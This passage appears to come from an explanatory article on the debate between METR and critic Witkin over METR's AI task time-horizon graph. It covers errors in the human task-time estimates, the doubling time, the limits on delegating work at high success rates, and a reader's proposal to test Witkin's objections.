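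METR's January statement gives a reason to expect a smaller effect on the long-run trend, which covers task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000. The same fivefold error, spread over that whole range, would lengthen the doubling time only from 7 months to about 8.5. Estimates of recent growth are more vulnerable to such errors. The statement credits METR's Tom Cunningham with pointing out that errors in the estimated times of the longest tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

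Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times. He expects that uncertainty to be enormous, but when ErnestScribbler later included it, the intervals widened only modestly.

METR agrees with Witkin about many misuses of the graph. In its January statement, METR rejects the idea that a system with a horizon of several hours can work alone for that long, or that people can safely delegate every shorter task to it. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. With a slope of 1, a system with a 27-hour horizon would reach 98% only on tasks of up to about 33 minutes, if the curve held that far. Horizons also depend on the type of work. METR puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

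METR still defends the horizon as a rough comparison with people, and the long-run growth rate on software and research tasks, while Witkin would discard the graph and look for better data. His objections to the claim about a day's engineering work are strong, but they don't account for the horizon's rise from seconds to hours.

A reader of Witkin's article suggested turning his objections into predictions. If hourly pay and unfamiliarity with the field inflated the engineers' times, a second group who know the field and earn a fixed fee per task should be faster, and the difference should be greatest on the long tasks.
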